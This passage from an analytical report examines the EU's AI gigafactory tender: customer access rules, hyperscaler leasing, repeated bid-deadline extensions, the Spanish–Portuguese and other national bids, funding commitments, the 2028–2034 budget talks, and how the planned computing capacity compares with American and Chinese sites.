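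The European AI Forum had asked EuroHPC JU to reserve capacity for European users, with priority for start-ups, small firms and research institutions. Other users would have needed prior approval, granted only if their access served Europe's strategic interests. The tender instead guarantees the public buyers a share for the users they serve and lets the consortium sell the rest to any customer the rules allow. The consortium needs approval only for foreign customers who might raise concerns.

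The Forum warned that "publicly funded computing capacity" could flow back to the hyperscalers. The objection would be stronger if the EU had paid grants for the equipment instead of buying hours for its own users. But the public order also helps to finance the whole centre. If a hyperscaler then rents most of it, European taxpayers will have helped to build capacity for a company whose market power they wanted to reduce. Many of the Forum's members would themselves benefit from reserved computing time.

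### The case for starting with outside customers

Open Future made a broader version of this argument in September 2026. Bidders must show they can attract customers, for example with letters of intent or signed contracts, but the customers do not have to be European. Open Future argued that the companies with enough demand to make such large centres viable will probably include the American firms that already dominate Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure. The EU could end up relying on revenue from those firms to support centres meant as an alternative to theirs.

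Open Future, citing a Commission impact assessment, noted that the owners of new European data centres often lease them to Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google because these contracts bring a faster return on investment. A gigafactory consortium would have the same incentive, so at least one bidder would very likely approach a hyperscaler.

But if a centre rents chips to Microsoft and is not owned by it, the European coordinator still decides what to do with the site when the lease ends, and the governance body has a say in who buys it. If nobody would otherwise finance the centre, renting to American companies for a few years may be a reasonable way to get a large site with a power connection under European control.

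Open Future also questioned whether Europe will need computing centres of this type and size. Building them before the demand exists would steer European AI towards uses that suit very large machines. This objection would apply even if all the customers were European, but its strength depends on how much demand Europe has for large-scale training and inference. The smaller centres' first public orders are split equally between managed development tools and finished AI services. Neither has to involve training a very large model, which makes the investment slightly less dependent on demand for such training.

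EuroHPC JU would let gigafactories accept outside customers early and replace some of them later. A gigafactory "may operate with a limited and controlled" group of direct customers at first, but bidders should present a plan with a timetable for serving as much of the European AI sector as possible. Each bidder proposes its own timetable, whereas the software rule sets a common date. The sovereignty conditions set no minimum share for European customers.

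The timing matters because accelerators age quickly. EuroHPC JU says in its FAQ that owners typically write them off over five years. If a hyperscaler rents most of a centre for its first four years, the European firms that follow will get chips that are nearly written off, unless the consortium has bought new ones. Those firms would benefit much more from a plan that offers them a growing share of the Phase 2 equipment than from one that makes them wait for the first leases to expire.

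The public buyers have one strong way to enforce such a plan, which is to withhold a Phase 2 order that could be worth four times as much as the first. EuroHPC JU requires a consortium to have met its contractual obligations before it can receive that order. If the contract includes the timetable for widening the customer base, a consortium that keeps most of its machine for American companies could lose the order. The threat will work only if the next EU budget funds Phase 2 and the consortium still needs the money once the hyperscalers are paying.

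## Moved deadlines and the bidders, August to December 2026

These conditions will not bind anyone until a consortium bids and wins, and bidding was still open in early December 2026. By then, EuroHPC JU had moved the closing date three times. Bids for the medium-scale projects in Lot 1 are now due twelve weeks later than planned, and bids for the large-scale projects in Lot 2 are due nearly seven weeks later.

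| Date of the news | Lot 1 bids due | Lot 2 bids due | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July 2026 (launch) | 12 November 2026 | 12 November 2026 | |
| 22 October | 3 December 2026 | 3 December 2026 | No bids had arrived, according to a press report |
| 5 November | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 | Member states needed time to finish their budgets |
| 27 November | 4 February 2027 | 30 December 2026 | Bidders needed time to prepare |

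EuroHPC JU said it extended the Lot 1 deadline in November to give all member states time to "complete their national budgetary procedures and submit financial commitments". Its earlier FAQ required member states to make their provisional promises binding six weeks before bids were due, which was 22 October for the original 3 December deadline. EuroHPC JU announced the extension two weeks after 22 October, so at least one Lot 1 country had probably missed that date. If the six-week rule still applies, the Lot 1 governments now have until 24 December.

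The latest deadline reported for Lot 2, 30 December, comes from the press. El Plural's *Bruselas retrasa hasta el 30 de diciembre las candidaturas para sus gigafactorías* (2026) reported it on 27 November. Three days later, the legal news site El Derecho published a fuller story from the news agency Europa Press, *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026), which cited unnamed sources. The story first implies that the new date covers all seven projects, then explains that the extension is for Lot 2. On 24 November, three days before El Plural's report, EuroHPC JU's own page still gave the deadline as 3 December.

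### The report that nobody had bid

*Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026), published on 22 October by the Spanish business site Economía Digital, reported that Brussels had postponed the deadline after receiving no offers. This is probably true, but the lack of offers is weak evidence of how many companies want to build a gigafactory.

The original deadline was still three weeks away. EuroHPC JU was accepting questions about the tender until 4 November and publishing the answers, so a consortium that bid in October would have missed the last of them. An early bid also earns no extra points. A bidder that waited could sign another investor, get a better quote for chips or lower its price. The application can run to 300 pages and needs evidence of land, permits, grid connections and financing. Under these rules, a sensible consortium would submit in the last few days.

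On 5 November, EuroHPC JU told bidders that, for technical reasons, it would disregard all "draft and submitted tenders" in the system and that they would have to enter them again. This does not show whether anyone had bid by then, because EuroHPC JU could have used that wording even if the system contained only drafts.

The postponements are better evidence of trouble than the absence of bids. An organiser that expected many good bids on 12 November would have had no reason to postpone the deadline. The second extension of Lot 2 is especially strong evidence, because it was announced only six days before the deadline and the stated reason was that bidders needed more time. Evidently, at least some of the consortia that EuroHPC JU wanted bids from were not ready. They may still be interested, since a company that had lost interest would not need almost four more weeks.

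New hardware requirements could be part of the explanation. On 19 November, Economía Digital's *Bruselas endurece las reglas de las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that Brussels was requiring more powerful chips, which would push consortia towards Nvidia's most expensive products. Two weeks earlier, EuroHPC JU had written that the content of the call documents had not changed. Those documents already called for the "latest state-of-the-art" chips, so this may have been a stricter reading of an existing rule. Even so, a consortium that had planned around older chips would have had to redo its costs, power plan and prices within two weeks.

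Outsiders may not learn the number of bids for months. EuroHPC JU treats tenders as confidential and will disclose nothing about the award until it has written to the bidders, so any earlier news must come from the consortia or from leaks.

### Spain's bid

Spain's bid is the best documented, and its preparations show why a consortium might need more time. According to El Derecho, the Spanish consortium consists of the national government, the government of Catalonia, the bank Santander, the construction group ACS, the telecoms company Telefónica and the Spanish AI company Multiverse Computing. It is competing in Lot 2.

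Spain's main site is Móra la Nova, a small town in southern Catalonia. Ebre Digital's *El govern espanyol afegeix un municipi madrileny a la candidatura* (2026) reported that the Spanish government added a second location in San Fernando de Henares, near Madrid, in January 2026 because it thought the pair would have a better chance. At the time, the government expected the project to attract up to €4 billion of public and private investment and to open in 2027 or 2028. Lockwood, who listed the known consortia in June, wrote that Telefónica was leading the project and would provide 10–15% of the capital.

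On 16 June the Spanish cabinet approved a €719 million investment in the consortium through SETT, a state-owned technology investment company, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *El Gobierno aprueba una inversión de 719 millones de euros* (2026). A week later the cabinet approved a €300 million payment to EuroHPC JU for gigafactories and quantum technology. The ministry's *España refuerza la autonomía tecnológica de Europa* (2026) called the payment indispensable for Spain to compete.

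Spain's €719 million is unusually large for a scheme that is supposed to be led by industry. If the project costs €4 billion, Spain would contribute 18% and Telefónica €400–600 million. A Lot 2 project could reach its Phase 1 minimum with 77 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, which would cost about €615 million at the $9.1 million per rack that Foxconn's figures imply. Spain could therefore pay for the first chips even if private investors were slow to commit, although the consortium would still need storage, buildings and power.

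But this makes the Spanish state both a part-owner of the seller and one of the buyers. The tender allows public bodies to join a consortium, but in its FAQ, EuroHPC JU advised governments not to discuss the content of future bids with particular consortia, so that all bidders would compete on equal terms. As an investor, Spain can hardly follow that advice unless SETT works separately from the officials who handle the purchase. The participating states also sit on the board that approves the winners, so Spain would presumably have to stay out of that decision.

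At the end of August, the digital minister, Óscar López, was "absolutely convinced" that Spain's gigafactory would be among the first, according to Europa Press' *López confía en que España acoja una de las tres primeras gigafactorías* (2026). Less than a month later, Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) reported that the bid was far from meeting the EU's deadlines. It had seven weeks left at that point, and the two extensions have added nearly seven more.

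Spain also held a general election on 29 November. The opposition People's Party won and has an absolute majority with the far-right Vox, according to a headline on El Derecho's site. The deadline now falls a month after the vote, when Spain may not yet have a new government. The June decisions should still allow the consortium to bid, but the next government will inherit the €719 million investment and have to find most of Spain's money for Phase 2.

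### Portugal's part in it

Spain and Portugal began exploring a joint bid in March, according to *Spain and Portugal explore a joint bid* (2026) from La Moncloa, the Spanish prime minister's office. On 25 June the Portuguese cabinet approved €200 million for the project. The Portuguese government's *AI Gigafactories boost technological sovereignty with a 200-million investment* (2026) presented Portugal as part of an Iberian bid. The news agency Lusa reported in *Governo aprova 200 ME para gigafábrica e reforça candidatura ibérica* (2026) that the state development bank, Banco Português de Fomento, leads the Portuguese side and that the two countries had already submitted their bid. That submission cannot have been for this tender, which EuroHPC JU opened five weeks later.

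Portugal's €200 million would buy computing time over seven years for companies, universities, research centres and public bodies. Unlike Spain, Portugal does not plan to own any of the company. An official told ECO News (*Portugal to back AI gigafactory as customer, not owner*, 2026) that the state would buy the computing time from a gigafactory built in Portugal.

That is hard to reconcile with a centre in Catalonia. Economía Digital's *España y Portugal, sin acuerdo para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) reported on 21 October, three weeks before bids were originally due, that the two countries had no agreement. Whatever the sticking point was, the tender gives them reason to disagree, because the EU divides its purchases in a cross-border project according to the number of accelerators at each site. Every accelerator that goes to Portugal therefore reduces Spain's share of the EU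 money.

Lusa reported that the Commission would match Portugal's €200 million. The EU's entire Phase 1 order for a large project is €200 million, so matching the full Portuguese sum in that phase would leave nothing to spend in Spain. If the EU spent the maximum of €1 billion over both phases, a Portuguese site with a fifth of the accelerators would earn €200 million. In a project of the minimum full size, 100,000 H100-equivalents, Portugal would have 20,000 and Spain 80,000, enough for the Spanish site to meet the 75,000 minimum on its own.

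Adding a Portuguese site would also probably leave the Madrid site, in San Fernando de Henares, without public orders. The tender allows a cross-border project only one eligible site per country, and Diari Catalunya's *Spain commits 300 million to European AI for gigafactory bid* describes San Fernando de Henares as a "sub-site" of the Catalan centre. The site would be no better off if Spain bid alone, because the EU buys only from the largest site when all the sites are in one country. The second location may still have helped the government politically.

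### The other bidders

Lockwood's list dates from before the tender opened, and some of the groups may have changed since. These are the main projects on it:

| Country | Lot | Lead | Other members or partners | Site and planned size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, with Portugal | 2 | Telefónica | SETT, ACS and others | Móra la Nova; 54 MW, later up to 179 MW |
| Germany | 2 | Deutsche Telekom | Brookfield, possibly Schwarz Group | |
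| Germany ("Blue Swan") | 2 | State of Bavaria | LRZ, Investa | Near Schweinfurt |
| France ("AION") | 1 | Scaleway | SiPearl, Bull, Hugging Face, GENCI, Inria | 200 MW in total; 288,000 H100-equivalents |
| Finland, with Estonia and Latvia | 1 | Nokia | | Kajaani, next to the LUMI supercomputer |
| Romania ("Black Sea") | None | No clear industry lead | | |

**Germany** had at least two rival groups. Deutsche Telekom, the country's largest telecoms company, had publicly discussed a partnership with Brookfield, a Canadian investment firm. The Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl, may also be involved. Deutsche Telekom has customers and experience with data centres, and Brookfield has money, so together they would meet much of what the financial experts look for. The tender rules allow a Canadian investor to join a consortium as long as it does not control the coordinator.

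Bavaria's state government leads the Blue Swan project. The Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ) would run the computer, and the property developer Investa would build the facility on the site of a former barracks. LRZ knows how to operate a very large computer, but finance makes up 40% of the quality score, and Lockwood found no industrial partner leading the bid. Blue Swan would need firm commitments from investors and a convincing plan for selling the capacity that the public sector does not buy. If both German groups bid and the German government pays for only one project, the higher-ranked one wins.

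**Italy and Greece** are the other countries in Lot 2, and Economía Digital counts them with Germany as Spain's rivals. If Spain and Portugal bid together, they are competing with those three countries for three places, so López's confidence was less bold than it sounds. If all four bids were acceptable and equally likely to win, Spain would have a three in four chance of a place. With a second German bid, its chance would be three in five.

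**France** has an unusually broad group, AION, led by Scaleway, a cloud company owned by the telecoms group Iliad. Its partners include the processor designer SiPearl, the supercomputer maker Bull, the AI platform Hugging Face, the national supercomputing agency GENCI and the public computer science institute Inria. SiPearl and Bull could help the bid earn points for European technology, and GENCI and Inria would know many of the users the public buyers want to serve.

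**Finland** is working with Estonia and Latvia, contributing countries that could help pay the national share. The Finnish site is next to a supercomputer, which should help with power, cooling and staff.

**Czechia, Denmark and Poland** also hope to host gigafactories in Lot 1. With France and Finland, that makes five countries for four places. TelcoTitans' *EU fires starting pistol on €30bn AI Gigafactory bidding process* names a Czech project, Gigafactory CZ, and lists the infrastructure company České Radiokomunikace among the organisations in the story. Poland had sent EuroHPC JU a commitment letter by the time the tender opened.

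**Romania** had formed a consortium for a gigafactory near the Black Sea but did not sign the joint procurement agreement. EuroHPC JU cannot select a project without a firm funding commitment from its host country, so the Romanian group cannot win an award in this tender unless the government joins late or the consortium moves its site. Sixteen member states had possible sites in the 2025 proposals. Ten remain as potential hosts, and at least some of the others dropped out because their governments did not commit money.

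With so few countries left, EuroHPC JU has a strong reason to wait. In *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches AI Gigafactories call* (2026), it expected the winners to be spread over at least seven member states. If two of the five Lot 1 hosts failed to pass their budgets in time, it could fill four places only by choosing two projects in one country, which would have to pay for both. A nine-week delay is worth accepting to avoid this. The delay does weaken competition, though, because a bidder that knows it has only one serious rival to beat has less reason to offer a low price.

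### What governments have promised

Bidders need to know which governments have committed money, and EuroHPC JU promised in its FAQ to publish the national commitments with the tender. They belong in Annex 2 of the specifications, but in the version dated 28 July, that annex contains only a note that EuroHPC JU would complete it "soon" and publish it when the call opened. EuroHPC JU published some information separately, such as *Poland AIGF Commitment Letter Annex III* (2026).

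Governments and the press have given these amounts:

| Country | Purchases of computing time | Other money |
|---|---|---|
| France | €100 million | |
| Portugal | €200 million over seven years | |
| Spain and Portugal, Phase 1 | €200 million | |
| Spain, Phase 2 | €50 million | €719 million invested in the consortium |

The rows overlap, because the Iberian total for Phase 1 presumably includes at least part of Portugal's €200 million. Spain's €300 million payment to EuroHPC JU also probably funds its purchases, with the rest going to quantum technology, so adding the payment would count the same money twice.

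For Phase 1, France has promised the minimum for one medium-scale project, and Spain and Portugal have together promised the minimum for a large one. These promises total €300 million of the €1 billion that member states must provide if all seven projects go ahead. Other governments may have promised the rest in letters to EuroHPC JU, but the extension of Lot 1 shows that some of those promises were not yet firm in November.

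Spain's Phase 2 commitment is much weaker, at €50 million against a national share of up to €800 million for a large project. This does not disqualify the bid, because states can increase their Phase 2 commitments later and the EU's own share is only an estimate. But a bank deciding whether to finance the expansion in Catalonia would see very little public money behind it from either Spain or the EU.

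### From the new deadlines to opening day

The Commission's timetable has not moved with the deadlines. At the launch, it expected to choose the winners in early 2027, according to Agence Europe, with signing and construction to begin later that year. At the end of November, after all three postponements, El Derecho still gave early 2027 as the date for the awards.

Selecting the projects in early 2027 is possible for Lot 2 but looks optimistic for Lot 1. If that means by the end of March, EuroHPC JU would have eight weeks from the Lot 1 deadline to have technical and financial experts read the bids, check the prices and scale scores, rank the projects and get the board's approval. The original plan allowed almost twenty weeks. An EU validation service must also examine who owns each successful coordinator before the award is final.

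A more realistic timetable allows the same time for each lot as the original plan. The estimates below assume four months from the deadline to the award and three more to signature, followed by the full 18 months for set-up:

| | Original plan | Lot 2 now | Lot 1 now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bids due | 12 November 2026 | 30 December 2026 | 4 February 2027 |
| Award | Mid-March 2027 | End of April 2027 | Early June 2027 |
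| Signature | Mid-June 2027 | End of July 2027 | Early September 2027 |
| Latest opening | Mid-December 2028 | End of January 2029 | Early March 2029 |
| Last Phase 1 payments | End of 2033 | Early 2034 | Early 2034 |

A centre could open sooner, because 18 months is the maximum. But to meet the mid-2028 date given in the launch coverage, a large project that signed at the end of July 2027 would have to be running within eleven months, and a medium-scale one that signed in September within ten. Only a consortium with a finished building and a power connection could feasibly do that.

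On these estimates, EuroHPC JU would sign all the contracts before the current EU budget ends on 31 December 2027, with five months to spare for Lot 2 and almost four for Lot 1. Meeting that deadline matters more than the opening date, because the €1 billion for Phase 1 comes from the current budget and is the only EU money that EuroHPC JU can promise.

The schedule has room for one more delay of the same length as Lot 1's, but not two. If getting from bids to signature takes seven months, EuroHPC JU needs all the bids by the end of May 2027. Even without another change to the deadline, the remaining time could run out if a government fails to confirm its share, a losing consortium challenges the result, or the ownership check finds that a foreign investor controls a coordinator.

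Consortia on the reserve lists could still get a contract after 2027. If the board approves the Lot 1 list in June 2027, the list will stay valid until June 2028, or up to a year longer for consortia willing to maintain their offers. If more EU money arrives, it goes first to the best-scoring project from either lot. But if the extra money is between €100 million and €200 million, it goes to the next project in Lot 1, because it would not cover the EU's share of a large project.

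## The next EU budget and the larger plans of November 2026

EuroHPC JU hopes to sign contracts in 2027 that would commit the EU's €1 billion for Phase 1. The €4 billion for Phase 2 depends on further decisions by several institutions, which had made none of them by early December 2026.

| Decision | Who takes it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The 2028–2034 budget | All 27 governments, with the consent of an absolute majority of the European Parliament | Leaders failed to agree in November |
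| The spending programmes under it | Parliament and the Council together | Still in negotiation |
| A successor to EuroHPC JU | The Council, after consulting Parliament | Not yet in place |
| A financing decision and a work programme | The Commission and the successor's board | Must wait for the programmes |
| The money for each year | Parliament and the Council, in the annual budget | The first, for 2028, is due in late 2027 |

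The €4 billion would most likely come from the European Competitiveness Fund, which the Commission has proposed for 2028–2034 and which would absorb Digital Europe. Some could also come from a new Horizon Europe, since Digital Europe and Horizon Europe help to finance EuroHPC JU today. These are inferences from the current arrangements, and the Commission could still divide the cost differently.

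The Competitiveness Fund would also pay for much else, including defence projects, so gigafactories would have to compete for its money. On 11 November, Cuomo (2026) reported in *Eurodeputati chiedono un fondo competitività più strategico* that members of Parliament's industry committee wanted the fund to be more strategic on defence.

The later steps can take months even after a budget deal. The current budget period began in January 2021, but the regulation that governs EuroHPC JU dates from 13 July of that year. If the next regulation came equally late in its budget period, it would date from mid-July 2028.

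### The November summit

The Commission proposed a budget of almost €2 trillion in July 2025. On 21 November 2026 António Costa, who chairs the European Council of national leaders, offered them about €1.78 trillion. According to EUalive's *Costa trims EU budget proposal by 10% to woo frugal states* (2026), this was €204 billion less than the Commission's proposal and also below an earlier compromise from Ireland, which held the rotating presidency of the Council.

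Whether Costa's text is good or bad for the gigafactories depends on the baseline. The Brussels Times' *Costa proposes EU funding shifts with spending hikes and revenue reforms* (2026) reported that it would raise competitiveness spending by 120% and defence spending by 232% from the 2021–2027 budget. But both were among the areas with the larger cuts from the Commission's proposal. The Commission's estimate of €4 billion for Phase 2 dates from July, before Costa made those cuts.

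The leaders met on 26 November and gave up early the next day, after more than twelve hours. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders fail to agree on seven-year budget* (2026) described a dispute over both size and priorities:

- Spain and Italy wanted more for agriculture and regional development.
- Germany and Sweden wanted a smaller budget with more emphasis on defence and security, and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, asked for deeper cuts.
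- The French president, Emmanuel Macron, called the proposed reductions a "strategic mistake".

Four of these five countries hope to host a gigafactory. Spain has put €719 million into its own consortium, yet at the summit it argued for the traditional spending that competes with programmes of this kind. Germany has at least two groups interested in a large project, yet it wants a smaller total budget. A government can want a gigafactory and still care more about its farmers or its net contribution. These positions suggest that no prospective host will hold up a budget deal for Phase 2.

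The leaders will try again on 17–18 December. Costa wants a deal by the end of the year, and Macron has said he could not conclude negotiations after 31 December because of France's presidential election. The Italian and Dutch prime ministers do not feel bound by that date. There is "serious doubt" about an agreement this year, according to Euronews' *What now for the EU budget after a chaotic, inconclusive summit?* (2026).

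Siegfried Mureșan, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, called Costa's proposal "unacceptable" because it was too small, so Parliament could reject a budget small enough to satisfy Germany.

The end of 2026 is a political target, and the legal deadline is the end of 2027, when the current budget expires. If the governments miss both, the EU treaties carry the 2027 spending limits over into 2028, so the EU can keep paying its bills, including those for Phase 1. But the current spending programmes also end in 2027, and without new ones there would be no legal basis for a Phase 2 order.

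Even if leaders reached a deal in December, bidders would still not know what will happen to the €4 billion. It is about 0.2% of Costa's total, too small for national leaders to settle at a summit. Officials and members of Parliament will decide on it later, when they negotiate the programmes. Bids for the large projects are due on 30 December, twelve days after the summit's scheduled end, and every bidder still has to include the full Phase 2 amount in its financial plan.

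### The €50 billion equity fund

On 25 November, the day before the leaders met, the Commission proposed a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund with a target size of €50 billion. The fund would buy stakes in European technology companies and make larger, riskier and longer-term investments than existing EU schemes (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU proposes €50bn Sovereign Tech Equity Fund for AI and quantum*). Its legal basis is in the Quantum Act, a draft law the Commission presented the same day, but Virkkunen said the fund would cover every technology the EU considers critical.

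The fund has no fixed budget. Gupta (2026), in *Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum*, reported that the Commission wants to pool EU, national and European Investment Bank money and hopes to attract six private euros for every public one. At that ratio, the public share of the €50 billion would be a seventh, or about €7 billion. The €50 billion total is ten times the EU's €5 billion for gigafactories, but its public share would be smaller than the €10 billion that the EU and member states plan to spend on computing time.

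All of the EU's share would come from within the next budget. The fund's size depends on the budget talks, according to *European Commission Proposes a €50 Billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund* (2026), an article on the investment site HedgeCo that relays Politico's reporting. The equity fund could therefore compete with Phase 2 for money.

The gigafactories' €4 billion, which would buy computing time, does not appear to be part of the €50 billion, which would buy shares. The fund could still support gigafactories, because EUbusiness' *EU proposes sovereign tech equity fund in boost for quantum research* (2026) reported that it would help pay for the Commission's June package on technological sovereignty as well as for quantum technology. If it could invest in a gigafactory consortium, it would provide money before the centre opens, which the tender does not. The existing Scaleup Europe Fund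 can invest up to €300 million in one company, and the Commission wants the new fund to go higher. An investment of that size would exceed the EU's whole Phase 1 order from a large project. It would also revive the approach of February 2025, when the Commission promised an investment fund for gigafactories.

The Scaleup Europe Fund is separate from the gigafactory money, although its target is also €5 billion. It backs fast-growing companies and has no role in the gigafactory tender. The European Commission's *Scaleup Europe Fund to start making investments* (2026) announced the last legal steps to establish the fund on 4 August, five days after the tender opened.

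Based on the EU's record, Gupta expects the new fund to be smaller and arrive later than announced. In Gupta's account, the EU tends to succeed when it buys something itself or guarantees a market, as with EuroHPC's supercomputers, and to fall short when it relies on other people's money. The 2022 Chips Act was supposed to bring in about €86 billion, of which the EU directly managed about 5%. The act aimed to raise Europe's share of the world chip market to 20% by 2030, but the Commission now forecasts 11.7%.

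The gigafactories fall between Gupta's two categories. The EU guarantees part of the market and plans to provide about 17% of the funding, more than three times its share under the Chips Act. But two-thirds of the money has to come from private investors, and a public promise may not be enough to keep them. Intel abandoned a chip plant in Magdeburg even though Germany had promised almost €9.9 billion towards it.

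### The €500 billion blueprint

On 30 November, five days after the equity fund, NewsIreland.EU's *EU launches €500bn AI push as Dublin defends US tech* (2026) reported that the Commission had received a "blueprint" for closing the AI gap with the United States and China. The €500 billion figure is ten times that of the equity fund. The blueprint's author is Jim Hagemann Snabe, a technology executive whom the Commission appointed as its special envoy for industrial AI.

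The headline is misleading, because the EU launched no €500 billion programme. Snabe's blueprint is a set of recommendations to von der Leyen. The €500 billion is the EU's estimate of the cost of keeping up in AI, and von der Leyen said that most of it would have to come from the private sector. The estimate is older than the blueprint. *EU plans to set up €50bn fund to support European tech companies* (Kitson, 2026) had already given it on 26 November as the investment needed for "broader autonomy" in technology.

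| | €50 billion fund | €500 billion figure |
|---|---|---|
| Who put it forward | The Commission | The Commission, as a cost estimate alongside Snabe's recommendations |
| Legal status | Part of a draft law that Parliament and the Council must approve | None |
| Period | To start by 2028; no end date reported | None reported, but the related computing target is for 2030 |
| Public money | About €7 billion, at the hoped-for ratio | A minority, with no amount reported |
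| New money | None yet; the EU's part depends on the 2028–2034 budget | None |
| Gigafactory money inside it | Apparently not | Possibly |

The €500 billion could cover gigafactories, because von der Leyen's list of what it would pay for included computing technology, energy and the mining of minerals for chips. If so, the whole €30 billion venture would be 6% of the estimated need, and the EU's own €5 billion would be 1%. Adding the three headline figures together would be wrong either way, because the estimate of total need presumably includes some of the money that the EU and investors already plan to spend.

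Snabe's own argument puts less weight on size. "The winner will not be the region with the most powerful AI," he wrote, but the society that is best at using it responsibly. This fits the managed platforms and ready-made services that public buyers will order from the gigafactories better than it fits the plan von der Leyen presented in Paris for training very large models. His argument also does little to justify spending on this scale, because a hospital can use AI well wherever the computer is, unless it worries about who controls the service.

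### Ireland and the American companies

NewsIreland.EU contrasted the €500 billion estimate with the Irish government's defence of American technology companies, many of which have their European base in Ireland. The government argues that Europe can become more resilient without shutting out international partners. The article quotes the AI minister, Niamh Smyth, as wanting Ireland and Europe to shape their digital future while "remaining open to international cooperation". Smyth said this in 2025, so she cannot have been objecting to either of the November plans.

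The Irish position is not an objection to the gigafactories either. Ireland signed the joint procurement agreement as a contributing country, and the tender already admits American investors, chips and customers. The position is also close to the EU's own language. A document in the Council of the EU's register describes technological sovereignty as "grounded in openness, partnership and fair competition" and rejects protectionism and "tech decoupling".

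Ireland's resistance to a digital tax matters more for Phase 2. To limit governments' contributions, Costa proposed new sources of EU revenue worth roughly €60 billion a year, including a 3% levy on some revenues of large technology companies. The package would raise €420 billion over seven years, nearly a quarter of the budget. The Irish prime minister rejects a digital tax, according to a headline on NewsIreland.EU, and every government has to agree to the budget. Without the levy, governments would have to find the money elsewhere or cut spending further.

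Some of the companies that a gigafactory might want as anchor customers would also have to pay the levy. This is unlikely to drive them away, since the levy would apply to their advertising, online platforms and data sales regardless of where they rent chips.

### If the Phase 2 money is late, cut or missing

A gigafactory that has finished Phase 1 keeps its five-year public order whatever happens to the next budget, as long as it delivers. A Phase 2 order binds the buyers only once they sign a specific contract for it. If they never sign, the consortium bears the cost of preparing to expand.

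| | Medium-scale project | Large project |
|---|---|---|
| Public orders it keeps | Up to €200 million (€40 million a year) | Up to €400 million (€80 million a year) |
| Public orders it loses | Up to €800 million | Up to €1.6 billion |
| Planned IT load left unused | 90–105 MW | 100–130 MW |

**A delay** is the mildest of the three cases. If a large project signs at the end of July 2027, a full five-year Phase 2 purchase would have to start by January 2031. Because the expansion can take 12 months, the buyers would have to sign by January 2030. A successor to EuroHPC JU that started work in mid-2028 would have about eighteen months before that deadline. If the buyers signed a year late, they could still buy four years of computing time.

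The consortium has to choose the size of its site and grid connection around 2027, so the uncertainty hurts it much earlier than the delay does.

**A cut** to the €4 billion for Phase 2 might do less damage than its size suggests. If all seven consortia built only the minimum at Phase 1 prices, the EU would owe them about €1.7 billion, so it could cut the budget by more than half and still pay its full 17%. Consortia with bigger plans would be hurt more. A large project that spent €4.7 billion on its expansion could expect €1.6 billion of public orders, or 34% of the cost. If the EU halved its share and the host country matched only that reduced amount, the orders would cover 17%, and investors would have to take the risk on another €800 million.

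With **no money at all**, the seven centres would have a combined minimum of 220,000 H100-equivalents instead of 600,000. The harm to each consortium would depend on what it had already built. Suppose, for illustration, that buildings, power and cooling cost €10 million per megawatt. A large project that had prepared its whole site would then have at least €1 billion tied up in empty space, two and a half times the value of its Phase 1 orders. A cautious consortium would secure the land and the grid connection first and build the halls in stages, which would limit the loss but slow later expansion.

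The host government could try to rescue the expansion by placing a larger order itself. But national money above the EU's share falls under State aid rules, so a government acting alone would probably need the Commission's approval.

A consortium could expand without public orders if it had enough commercial customers. Otherwise, it would have debts to service and a powered site to fill, and the American hyperscalers are the tenants most able to take 100 MW at short notice. The public governance body could object to a particular foreign customer, but it would be asking the consortium to turn down rent that public buyers could not replace.

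## Would the gigafactories narrow the gap with the United States and China?

The gigafactories would do little to narrow the gap with the United States, where companies are adding computing capacity much faster than the EU plans to. China's lead over Europe is far smaller. The seven centres would remove most of it if they all opened at full scale today, but they will probably not reach full scale until around 2030, and China will have built more by then. Researchers and investors disagree about whether computing power is what European AI lacks most.

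### Seven centres against single sites

At their minimum sizes, the seven gigafactories would together have 220,000 H100-equivalents in Phase 1 and 600,000 at full scale, when their IT load would be 930 MW. Some American companies already have about that much power at one site, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of data centres from satellite images, permits and company documents.

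| | IT load | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Seven gigafactories, Phase 1 minimum | 120–270 MW (a guide only) | 220,000 |
| Seven gigafactories, full-scale minimum | 930 MW | 600,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (SpaceX) | 946 MW | about 1.2 million |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (OpenAI) | 824 MW | |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia (Huawei) | 170 MW | 81,000 |

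The Huawei figures come from Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Horinger has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, which implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

The whole European programme therefore has about as much power as Colossus 2 but only half its computing capacity. This is because EuroHPC JU asks for far more power than the newest chips would need to reach the minimum capacity. If the consortia filled all 930 MW with Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, they would have about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, nearly three times the combined minimum. At the price per rack that Foxconn's figures imply, this would cost about €26 billion, close to the €29.4 billion of equipment at which the EU would pay its full €5 billion. So a programme that drew all the public money could have more computing capacity than Colossus 2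 has now.

The units make the European total look slightly better than it is. Epoch AI counts a chip's peak performance, while EuroHPC JU's score also includes memory speed and 4-bit arithmetic. If the seven centres reached their 600,000 H100 equivalents with Nvidia B200 chips, they would match only about 430,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic.

The American sites are still growing. Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028, about 2.4 times the load of all seven gigafactories. It also found that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A large gigafactory at its minimum full-scale capacity would have matched the September 2024 record of 100,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 1. A medium-scale one would have fallen short of the August 2024 record.

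The computing capacity that chipmakers sell each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, Epoch AI estimates. If that continues until March 2029, the estimated latest opening date for a Lot 1 centre, they will be selling about eleven times as much each quarter as when the tender opened. There are some signs of a slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. Broadcom shipped Google TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Four weeks of shipments at that rate would equal the combined minimum for all seven gigafactories.

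### Each region's share

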